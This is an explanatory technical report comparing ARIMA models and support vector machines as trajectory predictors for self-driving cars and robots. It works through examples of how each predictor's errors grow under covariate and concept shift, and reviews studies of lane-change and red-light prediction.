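# ARIMA models, support vector machines, recurrent networks and LSTMs as trajectory predictors for autonomous vehicles and robots, and their errors under distribution shift

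## What a trajectory predictor does and what can change after training

A trajectory predictor uses the recent states of a moving agent, usually its positions, to forecast the future states of that agent, which may be a car, a pedestrian, a drone or a robot arm. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because braking and steering take time, and the agents around it keep moving while it does either.

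Research on the safety of autonomous systems often groups four kinds of trajectory predictor together. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict the next value with a linear formula over recent values and forecast errors. Support vector machines (SVMs) fit a function that depends on only a subset of the training examples. Recurrent neural networks process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running memory of it. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps. All four get their parameters from recorded motion, so their forecasts may be unreliable when the motion they encounter in use differs from those recordings.

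### Between perception and planning

In a self-driving car, the predictor sits between perception and planning. Perception software detects other road users in the sensor data and tracks each one from frame to frame, producing a history of its positions. The predictor turns that history into a forecast. The planner then searches for a path that keeps clear of the forecast positions, and the controller turns the path into steering and braking. *Machine Learning for Autonomous Vehicle's Trajectory Prediction* (Bharilya and Kumar, 2023) describes the task as two steps, tracking and then prediction. Tracking errors become prediction errors because the predictor has no other information about where the road users were.

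The predictor receives the observed states x₀, …, xₜ and returns forecasts x̂ₜ₊₁, …, x̂ₜ₊H, where the horizon H is the number of steps forecast. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) require only that the predictor be a measurable function from observed states to predicted ones, a technical condition that practically every usable model meets.

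Models define a state differently. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses only a pair of coordinates. Many driving models add speed and heading. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) also supply the histories of other agents and a map of the lanes and their connections.

Engineers train a trajectory predictor on recordings that show both how an object moved and what it did next. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup with Argoverse 2, a public dataset of about 250,000 driving scenes from six US cities. Each scene lasts 11 seconds and is sampled ten times a second. The model receives the first 5 seconds as input, and training corrects its prediction against the last 6. Dataset makers also clean the tracks after recording, using computing time and viewpoints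 that a car on the road does not have. The training data therefore differs from what the predictor receives in use, even in the cities where the data was recorded.

### One path, a distribution or several candidates

The simplest forecast is a single path, which a planner can use directly. A Kalman filter, a classical method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, produces one when it assumes constant velocity. But Lindemann and colleagues point out that a single path doesn't show how wrong it may be. It is also a poor forecast when a vehicle could take one of several routes. If half the cars at a junction go straight on and half turn left, a model that minimises its average squared error will forecast a path between the two, which may cross the kerb.

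A predictor can instead return a probability distribution over futures, given the history and any other inputs. A common form is the Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions in which each component, or mode, represents one way the motion might go. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) shows how a planner can use one. The planner requires its own path to avoid a collision with probability at least p under every mode. The overall probability of no collision is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely each mode is, so it is also at least p. This bound applies to the probability calculated from the mixture, and the real risk can be quite different if the real car does something to which the mixture gives almost no weight.

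Leading driving models mostly return a short list of candidate paths. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) examined five such models, each of which gives six paths per road user and a confidence score for every path. Often these scores should not be read as probabilities. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), for example, does not require them to sum to 1, on the ground that a planner needs only their ranking. A planner can use the ranking to choose which path to consider first, but can't calculate the chance of a crash from it.

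According to *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026), a longer list of candidate trajectories brings the best candidate closer to the path actually taken but uses computing time that a moving car does not have, so engineers often prune the list before planning. When cars interact, the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten neighbours with six candidates each allow about 60 million.

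In the safety literature, ARIMA models, SVMs, recurrent networks and LSTMs mainly predict a single path. Uncertainty then has to be estimated separately, typically with conformal prediction, which measures the predictor's errors on trajectories kept out of training and uses them to compute an error bound for new cases.

### Why these four appear together

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) lists recurrent networks, LSTMs, SVMs and ARIMA models in one sentence as commonly used predictors for runtime verification. Runtime verification means checking a system against a written requirement while it operates, for example that an aircraft stay above 60 feet. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Part of the flight has not happened yet at the time of the check, so the method forecasts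 the rest and allows for errors in the forecasts.

That sentence has little support where vehicles are concerned. It cites six works: the original papers on LSTMs and support vector machines (SVMs), a standard time series textbook, an application of LSTMs to financial data, and one paper each on forecasting time series with SVMs and with ARIMA. None of the six titles mentions a car, a pedestrian or a robot. The experiments do not fill the gap, because they all use LSTMs. In one, the LSTM forecasts the height of a simulated F-16 five steps ahead. In another, it follows a box that a simulated robot arm carries, over up to 516 steps.

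The method allows for a bounded amount of shift and makes no assumption about the predictor, so none of this is a flaw in it. The list only has to show how wide the choice of predictor is. It would be misleading to read it as evidence that the four perform alike on the road, which the paper never tested. The earlier work by Lindemann and colleagues called only recurrent networks and LSTMs widely used. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the longer list almost word for word. The four names cover three families, since an LSTM is a recurrent network.

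Bharilya and Kumar reviewed more than two hundred studies in driving research. Their table of conventional methods includes motion equations, Kalman filters, Monte Carlo simulation, Gaussian processes, hidden Markov models and several others, but not ARIMA or SVMs. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) does include SVMs in its short history, as models of driver behaviour that depended on predefined motion categories, which limited them in dense traffic.

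Recurrent networks are more relevant to driving, but they are an older approach. *SIPTraj* (2026) traces the field from recurrent models such as Social LSTM to transformers, which are neural networks built on attention. A recurrent network carries the past forward in a running memory, whereas attention gives the model direct access to every observed step, neighbour and stretch of lane, with learned weights determining how much each one counts. In *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace this development through systems such as Wayformer, MTR and QCNet to MotionLM, which divides motion into discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Salehi and colleagues report in *Mind the Noise* that transformers forecast more accurately than recurrent networks. However, many transformers need a detailed and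 current map, which *SIPTraj* considers a weakness where map coverage is poor.

The older kinds of predictor therefore still have some uses. A robot arm doesn't move in lanes, and its owner may have few recordings. Zhao and colleagues trained the LSTM for their arm on 192 trajectories, while Argoverse 2 has a quarter of a million scenes. A small recurrent network is well suited to monitoring a single machine from a few measured quantities. The case for ARIMA and SVMs is weaker and rests mostly on convenience. They are quick to fit on little data, so they are reasonable baselines and candidates for a monitor with little computing power.

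### What can change after training

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the predictor meets in use. (The data for measuring its errors normally come from the same source as the training data, so they go out of date together.) Write h for a history and f for the future that follows it. The probability of seeing both is

P(h, f) = P(h) · P(f | h),

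and either factor can change.

Covariate shift is a change in P(h), how often each history occurs, while the same history still leads to the same futures. For example, a predictor trained on city streets and then used on a motorway will receive some histories that never occurred in training. The cars are faster than any in the recordings, but a car at steady speed still tends to stay at that speed.

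Concept shift is a change in P(f | h), so the same history now leads to different futures. Suppose a council puts up a stop sign just past a bend. Cars approach the bend as they did before, and then they stop. Whether this is concept shift depends on the predictor's inputs. It is for a predictor that takes only positions as input, as the four kinds of predictor in this report do in their basic form. A predictor with an up-to-date map also receives the sign as input, and if it has learned how drivers treat stop signs elsewhere, it may not need a new rule.

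The robot's own actions can also cause a shift. Suppose the recordings show human drivers who leave short gaps, but the self-driving car leaves long ones. Drivers in the next lane notice and cut in, even after a steady history that would otherwise have led them to stay in lane. This is concept shift, and covariate shift tends to follow because histories with a recent cut-in become more common. The problem is hard to remove by retraining, because new recordings improve the forecasts, better forecasts change how the car drives, and other drivers may then adjust again.

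Real changes rarely involve only one type of shift. Navarro and colleagues mention unfamiliar road layouts, unexpected manoeuvres and erratic driving, while Zhao and colleagues mention weather, traffic and the move from a simulator to the real machine. Sensor noise changes both the distribution of observed histories and the distribution of futures given a history, so it is more than covariate shift, even though drivers behave as before. One noisy history can arise from several different true motions, so the futures that follow it are more spread out than those that follow the same history in clean data. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi and colleagues gave noisy positions to models trained on clean ones, and errors grew up to sixfold.

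### Three cars on a straight road

For example, a sensor might record a car's position along a straight road every 0.5 seconds. In the training data, cars advance 4 to 6 metres per step, with an average of 5 metres, or about 36 km/h. The predictor takes five positions and forecasts the next four, a horizon of 2 seconds.

| Car | Observed positions (m) | Next positions (m) | Coming steps (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
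| Usual | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25, 30, 35, 40 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Faster | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Braking | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 24, 27, 29, 30 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The plainest forecast comes from the constant-velocity model, which repeats the last observed displacement at every future step:

x̂ₜ₊ₖ = xₜ + k · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁), for k = 1, …, H.

The constant-velocity model has no parameters to learn, so it needs no training data. It repeats the last displacement at each step. The usual car's last two positions are 15 and 20 metres, so the displacement is 5 metres and the forecast is 25, 30, 35 and 40 metres. Bharilya and Kumar rate physics-based models like this one as accurate over short horizons, typically no more than a second, and weak on complex manoeuvres.

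The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and true positions over the horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. Both are zero for the usual car under constant velocity.

The faster car is an example of covariate shift. It follows the same rule as the usual car, continuing at the steady speed shown in its history, but its 10-metre steps are well outside the training range of 4 to 6 metres. A monitor could notice this before any forecast goes wrong, since the longer steps already appear in the history.

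The braking car is an example of concept shift only if cars with this history now brake more often than they did in the recordings, as they would at the new stop sign. A single braking car may just be a rare event, which even good training data contain. In either case, the usual car and the braking car have identical histories up to the 20-metre mark, so any single-path model that uses only positions, whether ARIMA, SVM, recurrent network or LSTM, must give them the same forecast. That forecast must be wrong for at least one of the cars, and it is impossible to tell which from the five observed positions.

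## ARIMA models

An ARIMA model combines autoregression (AR), differencing (the "integrated" part, I) and a moving average (MA) in a linear formula that it applies to a single series of numbers. For a moving agent, that series is one coordinate of its position, so predicting a car's path on a flat road requires either two models, one per coordinate, or a joint version that links them.

### The three parts

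Autoregression predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent ones. With a single past value, the model is

xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where c is a constant, φ is a weight and εₜ is noise, meaning whatever the formula fails to predict. The model assumes that the noise averages zero, keeps the same variance σ² throughout and has no correlation from one step to the next. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the forecasts settle towards a fixed level, c/(1 − φ). That can suit the speed of a car in steady traffic. It makes no sense for the car's position, because a car driving down a road does not return to its average spot on it.

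Engineers therefore difference the positions first. The first difference, ∇xₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, is the distance covered in one step. The second difference, ∇²xₜ = xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂, is the change in that distance, which is proportional to acceleration. The model forecasts the differences, and summing them gives positions. The "integrated" in ARIMA refers to this summing.

The moving-average part adds a weighted sum of recent forecast errors to the forecast, which helps when the sensor is noisy. Despite its name, it does not average positions. If one reading puts a car 0.3 metres too far forward, the step leading to that reading looks 0.3 metres too long and the next one looks 0.3 metres too short. A negative weight on the latest error allows for this by shortening the next forecast step.

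If wₜ is the series after d rounds of differencing, the full ARIMA(p, d, q) model is

wₜ = c + Σᵢ φᵢwₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ + Σⱼ θⱼεₜ₋ⱼ,

with i running from 1 to p and j from 1 to q. So p is the number of past values in the formula, and q is the number of past errors.

### Choosing the orders, fitting and forecasting

The usual procedure for choosing and estimating ARIMA models is an iterative method from the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. *Privacy-Friendly Mobility Analytics using Aggregate Location Data* (2016) builds on this method to model how many people pass through places such as underground stations.

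The modeller first differences the series until its mean and spread look stable, and the number of differences taken is d. The modeller then makes a first choice of p and q from two plots. The first shows the correlation between values k steps apart, and the second shows the same correlation after removing the effect of the values in between. The second plot falls to about zero after lag p if the series is purely autoregressive, and the first does so after lag q if it is a pure moving average. The modeller then estimates the coefficients, usually by maximum likelihood, and checks whether the remaining errors are correlated. If they are, the orders were wrong and the modeller starts again.

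Instead of using the plots, software often fits every combination of orders in a grid and keeps the one with the lowest penalised score, such as AIC = 2k − 2 ln L or BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood. *Real time Traffic Flow Parameters Prediction with Basic Safety Messages* (2018) chose its orders by AIC. *When Traffic Flow Prediction Meets Wireless Big Data Analytics* (2017) used BIC instead, and its tuned ARIMA had a lower error on transport data than an untuned one. Both scores measure how well the model predicts one step ahead, so the chosen orders may not be the best ones for a planner that needs predictions several seconds ahead.

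To forecast, the software sets future noise to zero and applies the equation to predict the next value. It then treats that forecast as an observation and applies the equation again, continuing until it reaches the horizon.

### One track or many

Statisticians designed this procedure for a single long series, which a trajectory predictor rarely has. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) follows the standard protocol for pedestrian data, in which the model receives 8 positions over 3.2 seconds and forecasts the next 12 over 4.8 seconds. Differencing 8 positions twice leaves 6 values. *Enhancing Prediction and Analysis of UK Road Traffic Accident Severity Using AI* (2023) gives a rule of thumb of at least 40 observations. This threshold is only a rough guide for trajectories because the study concerns accident statistics, but collecting 40 positions at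 the pedestrian sampling rate would take 16 seconds. The 5-second histories in Argoverse 2 contain 50 positions but may include no braking or turning.

An engineer can refit an ARIMA model to each agent's own history or fit it once to many agents. Refitting adapts the coefficients to the agent, which helps when that agent differs from those in the recordings, but estimates from only a few observations are erratic. A pooled fit uses thousands of tracks and gives stable coefficients, which describe the average agent in the pool. A compromise is to take the weights from the pooled fit and estimate only the mean step from the agent's own history.

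### Constant velocity as an ARIMA model

The constant-velocity model is an ARIMA model with nothing left to estimate except the noise level. With p = 0, d = 2, q = 0 and no constant, the equation becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + εₜ₊₁.

Setting the noise to zero gives x̂ₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁), the last position plus the last displacement. Each further step adds the same displacement, so this is the constant-velocity forecast.

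The ARIMA form adds an estimate of how far off that forecast is likely to be. In ARIMA(0,2,0), noise at the first future step changes the agent's speed from then on, so by step h it has moved the agent by h times its own size. Noise at the second step counts h − 1 times, and so on down to the last, which counts once. The noise terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to

σ²(1² + 2² + … + h²) = σ²h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6.

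In a random walk, ARIMA(0,1,0), each noise term shifts the position once and causes no further movement, so the forecast error variance at step h is only hσ².

With positions every 0.5 seconds, a 2-second horizon is 4 steps and a 5-second horizon is 10.

| Model | Variance at 2 s | Standard deviation at 2 s | Variance at 5 s | Standard deviation at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 4σ² | 2σ | 10σ² | 3.2σ |
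| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 30σ² | 5.5σ | 385σ² | 19.6σ |

The two rows are not directly comparable, because σ measures variation in the step itself for the random walk and variation in the change of step for the constant-velocity model, ARIMA(0,2,0). For example, steps might vary by 0.5 metres around their mean, while the change from one step to the next varies by 0.2 metres. Both models then have a standard deviation of about 1 metre at 2 seconds, but at 5 seconds it is 1.6 metres for the random walk and 3.9 metres for constant velocity. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% interval around the constant-velocity forecast at 5 seconds covers about 15 metres of road, which leaves few options on a city street for a planner that has to avoid the whole interval.

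The random walk's narrower interval does not make it the better model, because the interval assumes that each step varies independently around a common mean, and real cars tend to hold their speed. If the common mean is 5 metres per step, a car that steadily covers 6 metres per step will be 10 metres past its forecast position after 5 seconds (10 steps), which is more than six of the model's standard deviations.

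### The faster car

The faster car in the three-car example has reached 40 metres by moving 10 metres per step, twice the training average, and it keeps that speed.

ARIMA(0,2,0) forecasts the car's next four positions exactly. The second difference removes the car's starting point and speed, so neither has to resemble the training data. The same is true of any ARIMA model with d = 2 and no constant term, because adding a steady speed to the history adds the same speed to the forecast.

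An ARIMA(1,1,0) fitted to the training cars behaves differently. Suppose its mean step is 5 metres and its coefficient is 0.5. Each forecast step is then 5 metres plus half the amount by which the previous step exceeded 5 metres, so the observed 10-metre step leads to steps of 7.5, 6.25, 5.63 and 5.31 metres. The forecast positions are 47.5, 53.8, 59.4 and 64.7 metres. The forecast has the car slowing towards the mean step, as cars may well have done after the fastest steps in the training data.

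| Model | Forecast positions (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,1,0), no constant | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 25 | 40 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0), mean step 5 m | 45, 50, 55, 60 | 12.5 | 20 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), mean step 5 m, coefficient 0.5 | 47.5, 53.8, 59.4, 64.7 | 8.7 | 15.3 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0 | 0 |

Refitting the ARIMA(1,1,0) to the car's own four steps would remove its error, because those steps average 10 metres and with that mean the forecast is exact whatever the coefficient. ARIMA's error under covariate shift therefore depends on the model's orders and on whose data it was fitted to. Here the same shift produces a final error of either zero or 40 metres.

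More differencing can make forecasts worse. ARIMA(0,3,0) repeats the last change in step, so it is a constant-acceleration model. Once the braking car has taken its first shorter step and reached 24 metres, this model forecasts its next three positions exactly, as 27, 29 and 30 metres, while constant velocity gives 28, 32 and 36. But it also predicts that the car will drive backwards after 2 seconds. Its forecast error variance is 146σ² at 4 time steps and 7,942σ² at 10, so a small error in the last few readings can cause a large error in a long forecast.

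### Limits of the model

A basic ARIMA model takes only the agent's own past as input, so it cannot use a map or account for a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car. An extended form adds outside variables, as *Greenhouse Gas Emission Prediction on Road Network using Deep Sequence Learning* (2020) does for emissions on road links, but it needs the future values of those variables. A map gives the curve of the road ahead, but the speed of the car in front must itself be forecast. Because ARIMA has no spatial dimension, the emissions study also needed a separate model for every link, which it describes as a major shortcoming.

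If the noise in an ARIMA model is normally distributed, the forecast distribution is a single bell curve. At a junction, this curve can widen to cover both routes, but it cannot form a separate peak for each.

A linear model such as ARIMA can follow a curve, but the coefficient it needs depends on how sharply the agent turns. When an agent turns steadily through an angle ω at each step, each coordinate w of its displacement traces a sine wave that satisfies wₜ = 2cos(ω)wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂ exactly. The coefficient 2cos(ω) is 1.97 for a turn of 10 degrees per step and 1.73 for 30 degrees, so no single pooled model is right for both.

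The intervals can also be misleading, because σ is estimated from past motion and stays fixed over the forecast. Suppose again that σ is 0.2 metres for ARIMA(0,2,0), estimated from steady driving. The braking car then shortens its step by 1 metre four times in a row. Each change is five standard deviations, and all four have the same sign, although the model assumes that they are independent. After 2 seconds, the car is 10 metres short of its forecast position, while the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.1 metres. Refitting would raise σ only once the braking appeared in the history, so the interval is most misleading just as the manoeuvre starts.

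### Tests on vehicles, people and robots

Few studies test ARIMA on individual moving agents, and several of those use only the autoregressive part. Much of the transport research forecasts totals instead. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Route Planning for Minimizing Travel Time* (2020) uses ARIMA to predict how many pedestrians will be in an area, which doesn't help predict any one pedestrian's path.

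Roboticists have used autoregressive models to help robots avoid moving obstacles. Kehtarnavaz and Li, in *A Collision-Free Navigation Scheme in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, forecast the positions of two objects so that a simulated mobile robot could plan a path around them. Elnagar and Gupta (1998), in *Motion prediction of moving objects based on autoregressive model*, forecast an obstacle's orientation as well as its position. *Path Planning for Mobile Robot Based on Autoregressive Model*, also tested in simulation, treats each forecast position as a stationary obstacle. This method makes no allowance for forecast error, so its safety depends on the forecast's accuracy.

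*Capturing vehicular space headway using low-cost LIDAR* (2019) tested ARIMA models on data from a real sensor. A car drove towards a parked vehicle at a constant 10 mph while a laser sensor measured the gap, from 26 metres down to 10. ARIMA(0,1,1) had the smallest error of the orders tried. With no constant, that model is equivalent to exponential smoothing, which filters noisy readings well but forecasts the same gap at every future step. Because the run lasted under 4 seconds at a constant speed, it mainly tested how well the model handled sensor noise.

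Alzyout and Alsmirat (2020), in *Performance of design options of automated ARIMA model construction*, apply ARIMA to vehicle positions from GPS, which is the closest match to its role in the safety literature. Other papers forecast speed. *Cloud-Based Vehicle Velocity Prediction Based on Seasonal Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average Processes* (2018) adds terms for regularly repeating patterns. *Improving Electric Vehicle Speed Forecasting Using a Hybrid LSTM-Based Approach* combines ARIMA with an LSTM, and the combination generally does better than the LSTM alone. Speed forecasts are useful for managing a hybrid engine, but a steady speed error of 1 metre per second becomes a position error of 5 metres after 5 seconds.

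Hellbach, Eggert and colleagues (2009) ran the most informative test of refitting in *Experimental Evaluation of Approaches for Long Term Prediction of Human Movement Trajectories*. They used 25 recordings of human movement, sampled 60 times a second, and fitted their models to about 17 seconds of each track before forecasting up to 8.3 seconds ahead. Their two baselines, repeating the last position and extending the line through the last two, are equivalent to ARIMA(0,1,0) and ARIMA(0,2,0). The autoregressive models, which often worked best with around 100 past values, did barely better than the stronger baseline. On artificial series made of sine waves, one of them had the lowest average error of any method. This is expected, because sine waves follow a linear formula and human movement mostly doesn't. The errors are relative to the variance of each track, so they do not convert into metres.

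When Hellbach and colleagues also cut the fitting data to 5 seconds, the three strongest methods all became less accurate. None of the three was autoregressive, but other models that have to learn from one agent's recent past may have the same problem. The autoregressive models were fast enough, taking at most about 10 milliseconds per forecast step. Hellbach and colleagues left full ARIMA models to future work.

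The best figures for a pooled fit come from a master's thesis by Ma (2022), *Deep learning based motion prediction algorithms for autonomous driving*. Ma trained one linear autoregressive model on about 800,000 records from 130 vehicles at roundabouts. In four simulated situations with a 4-second horizon, its ADE ranged from 1.18 to 1.67 metres and its FDE from 2.72 to 4.54 metres. A physics-based model had a higher ADE in all four situations, but by only one centimetre in one of them.

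These figures overstate ARIMA's accuracy as a trajectory predictor. Ma's model also received the road's curvature and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. It forecast acceleration, and the simulator that turned this into positions pulled each vehicle towards the centre of its lane. The result also depended heavily on how Ma scaled the inputs, which for the figures above was with averages from the whole dataset. With batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs using small groups of training examples, the ADE rose to between 1.76 and 2.37 metres, and the physics-based model was more accurate in every situation.

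Ma also compared two ways of producing the 40 forecast steps. The root mean square error in acceleration was 0.69 when the model forecast all 40 steps at once and 1.40 when it fed each forecast back in as the next input, as ARIMA does. According to Ma, the data included only stretches with no pedestrian or intersection ahead, so the model had little chance to learn how drivers brake, and the tests could hardly measure whether it had.

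## Support vector machines

Unlike an ARIMA model, which applies one linear formula to every history, a support vector machine (SVM) can learn a relation that varies with the history, so it can treat a car in a sharp bend differently from a car on a straight road. Driving researchers use SVMs in two ways. An SVM classifier predicts the manoeuvre a driver is about to make, such as keeping lane, changing left or changing right, and another model then generates the path. Support vector regression (SVR) forecasts coordinates or displacements directly, so only SVR predicts trajectories by itself. The better-documented driving studies mostly use classifiers.

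### Naming the manoeuvre

The basic classifier has two classes, for example y = 1 for a lane change and y = −1 for keeping lane. Its input x is a list of numbers describing the recent history. In the simplest version, the sign of w·x + b decides the class, where w holds one weight per input and b is a constant. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin. The margin is the band between the two classes, and its width is 2/‖w‖. Real classes overlap, so training allows exceptions at a price. It minimises

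½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack ξᵢ is zero if example i lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and it exceeds 1 if the example is on the wrong side. A large penalty C makes the boundary fit stray examples more closely, while a small C widens the margin but allows more mistakes.

A flat boundary is often too crude. A kernel K(xᵢ, x), which measures the similarity of two histories, lets the boundary curve. Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2011), in *Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data*, write the resulting classifier as

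D(x) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b).

Training usually sets many of the weights αᵢ to zero. The remaining examples are the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. The studies below mostly use the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function,

K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2s²).

It equals 1 for identical histories and falls towards 0 as they grow apart, at a rate that depends on the width s.

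The classifier's sum is a score, which engineers can convert to a probability by fitting another function. They can also combine several two-class SVMs to cover three manoeuvres. The path model can then predict one path per manoeuvre, each with its own probability, which avoids forecasting a car halfway between two lanes.

### Early work on drivers' intentions

Mandalia and Salvucci (2005), in *Using Support Vector Machines for Lane-Change Detection*, used data from an instrumented car to infer when its driver meant to change lanes. Kumar (2012), in *Learning Based Approach for Online Lane Change Intention Prediction*, describes their inputs as variances of quantities such as speed and steering angle over short windows. Their best results, with a recognition accuracy of 97.9%, came from overlapping windows and lane positions alone. The classifier made 87% of its correct detections within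 0.3 seconds of the start of the manoeuvre, so it mostly recognised lane changes that had already begun. Variance has a weakness as an input, because it also rises when a driver merely weaves within the lane.

A system that observes other cars has less information. Woo and Ji argue that it should use only what it can measure from outside, which rules out steering angle, eye movement and head motion. It can still use lane position.

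Aoude and colleagues used an SVM to predict whether a car approaching a traffic light in Christiansburg, Virginia, would stop or run the red light. Roadside radar units had recorded about three million approaches, from which the researchers selected 1,673 violations and 13,724 compliant stops. Their initial tests used 400 trajectories. The SVM received the means and variances of distance, speed and acceleration over a short sliding window. A Bayesian filter then combined its successive outputs into a running probability, which kept one odd reading from changing the prediction. The system had to decide when the car was 1.6 seconds or 10 metres from the intersection, whichever came first.

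At one setting, the system caught 84.7% of violators and wrongly flagged 7.1% of compliant drivers. A method based on hidden Markov models, which treat driving as a sequence of unobserved modes, caught more violators once the false positive rate could exceed 10%, but the SVM did better below that rate.

The usefulness of such an alarm also depends on how many drivers run the light. About 11% of the selected trajectories were violations, and at that rate roughly four in ten alarms would be false. If only 1% of drivers ran the light, about nine in ten alarms would be false with the same classifier and error rates. A shift in how often a behaviour occurs can therefore make an alarm unreliable, even if the behaviour itself stays the same.

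Kumar applied the same combination of SVM and Bayesian filter to lane changes, using three classes and data from an experimental Lexus. The system detected all 69 lane changes (a recall of 1), but its average precision was 0.72, so more than a quarter of its alarms were false. The thesis and the later paper on this method, *Learning-based approach for online lane change intention prediction*, both report lead times of 1.3 seconds on average and 3.29 seconds at most.

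Deng (2013), in *A Study on Lane-Change Recognition Using Support Vector Machine*, trained a model on simulated lane changes and data on driving without lane changes, then tested it on lane changes recorded in the field. The model correctly classified up to 85% of single lane changes. This is encouraging for transfer from simulator to road, but 85% is the best case, and it doesn't account for false alarms because it covers only lane changes.

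Researchers have since turned to other methods. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) lists SVMs among the traditional approaches, which it covers before deep learning.

### Lane changes on a Spanish highway

Izquierdo, Parra and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle Trajectory and Lane Change Prediction Using ANN and SVM Classifiers*, describe in more detail how well an SVM performs at different lead times. They drove an instrumented car for about an hour over 100 km of highway between Alcalá de Henares and Guadalajara and recorded 186 lane changes. They trained the classifier on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

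The SVM's inputs were the car's lateral position, its heading relative to the road and its lateral speed, sampled ten times a second over the last two seconds. Izquierdo and colleagues also gave it the lateral positions that a neural network had forecast for the next four seconds. The SVM had a Gaussian kernel, and its training labels marked a lane change from four seconds before the car's centre crossed the line until three seconds after.

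| Prediction time | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 2 s | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 3 s | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 4 s | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the SVM can precisely detect a lane change 3 seconds before it happens, meaning before the car crosses the line. An average lane change in these data took about 6 seconds, half of it before the crossing, so a 3-second warning comes at about the time the car starts to move across. The classifier clearly anticipates the manoeuvre only at 4 seconds before the crossing, where it misses more than a quarter of the positive cases.

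The false positive rates may be high enough to be a nuisance in practice. If the rates are per sample, as the paper's discussion of one isolated false positive suggests, a rate of 0.07 means about 42 wrong samples in every minute of lane keeping. Izquierdo and colleagues propose a delay and a low-pass filter to remove many of them, which would shorten the lead time.

The test also favoured the classifier in two ways. The car measured its own motion against a highly accurate map, so the inputs were cleaner than those another car's sensors would supply. The training and test data also came from the same drive on the same highway, so the results have little bearing on other roads.

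### Why accuracy is not a position error

Classification accuracy can't be converted into ADE or FDE by a formula, because it counts correct labels while they average distances. In the three-car example, the braking car stays in its lane, so "keep lane" is the correct label, but a constant-velocity path drawn for that label ends 10 metres too far down the road. A correct "change left" label also doesn't specify when the car will move over. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the path model completes the lane change just as the real car begins it, the forecast is 3.5 metres off sideways. Conversely, a wrong label may produce an error of only centimetres over the next half second.

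Accuracy also depends on the mix of classes. A classifier that labelled every driver compliant would be correct for 89% of the trajectories Aoude and colleagues selected, but it would identify no violators.

Izquierdo and colleagues report errors in metres for their neural networks but not for the SVM. The best network had a mean lateral error of 0.70 metres at 4 seconds on the Spanish highway, but they did not measure error along the road. To find the position error of a system that contains a classifier, an engineer has to run the whole system and measure the error in the path it outputs. A safety bound on distance also requires this error.

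### Forecasting positions by regression

SVR keeps the SVM's penalty on large weights but fits numbers instead of classes. It ignores any error of up to ε and charges only for the excess, so the loss for a true value y and forecast f(x) is

max(0, |y − f(x)| − ε).

For positions, this ε is a tolerance in metres that the engineer chooses. It is unrelated to the noise εₜ in an ARIMA model, and to the shift bound, also written ε, which limits how far the conditions in use may differ from those in the calibration data. Training minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the summed loss, an objective that *On model selection for scalable time series forecasting in transport networks* (2019) uses to predict traffic speeds. With a kernel, the forecast becomes

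f(x) = Σᵢ (αᵢ − αᵢ*)K(xᵢ, x) + b,

a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, plus a constant. *Modeling Traffic Congestion in Developing Countries using Google Maps Data* (2020) uses this form with a Gaussian kernel, because a linear model could not predict its data. Examples that the fitted function passes within less than ε get a weight of zero. No example can have a weight larger than C in size.

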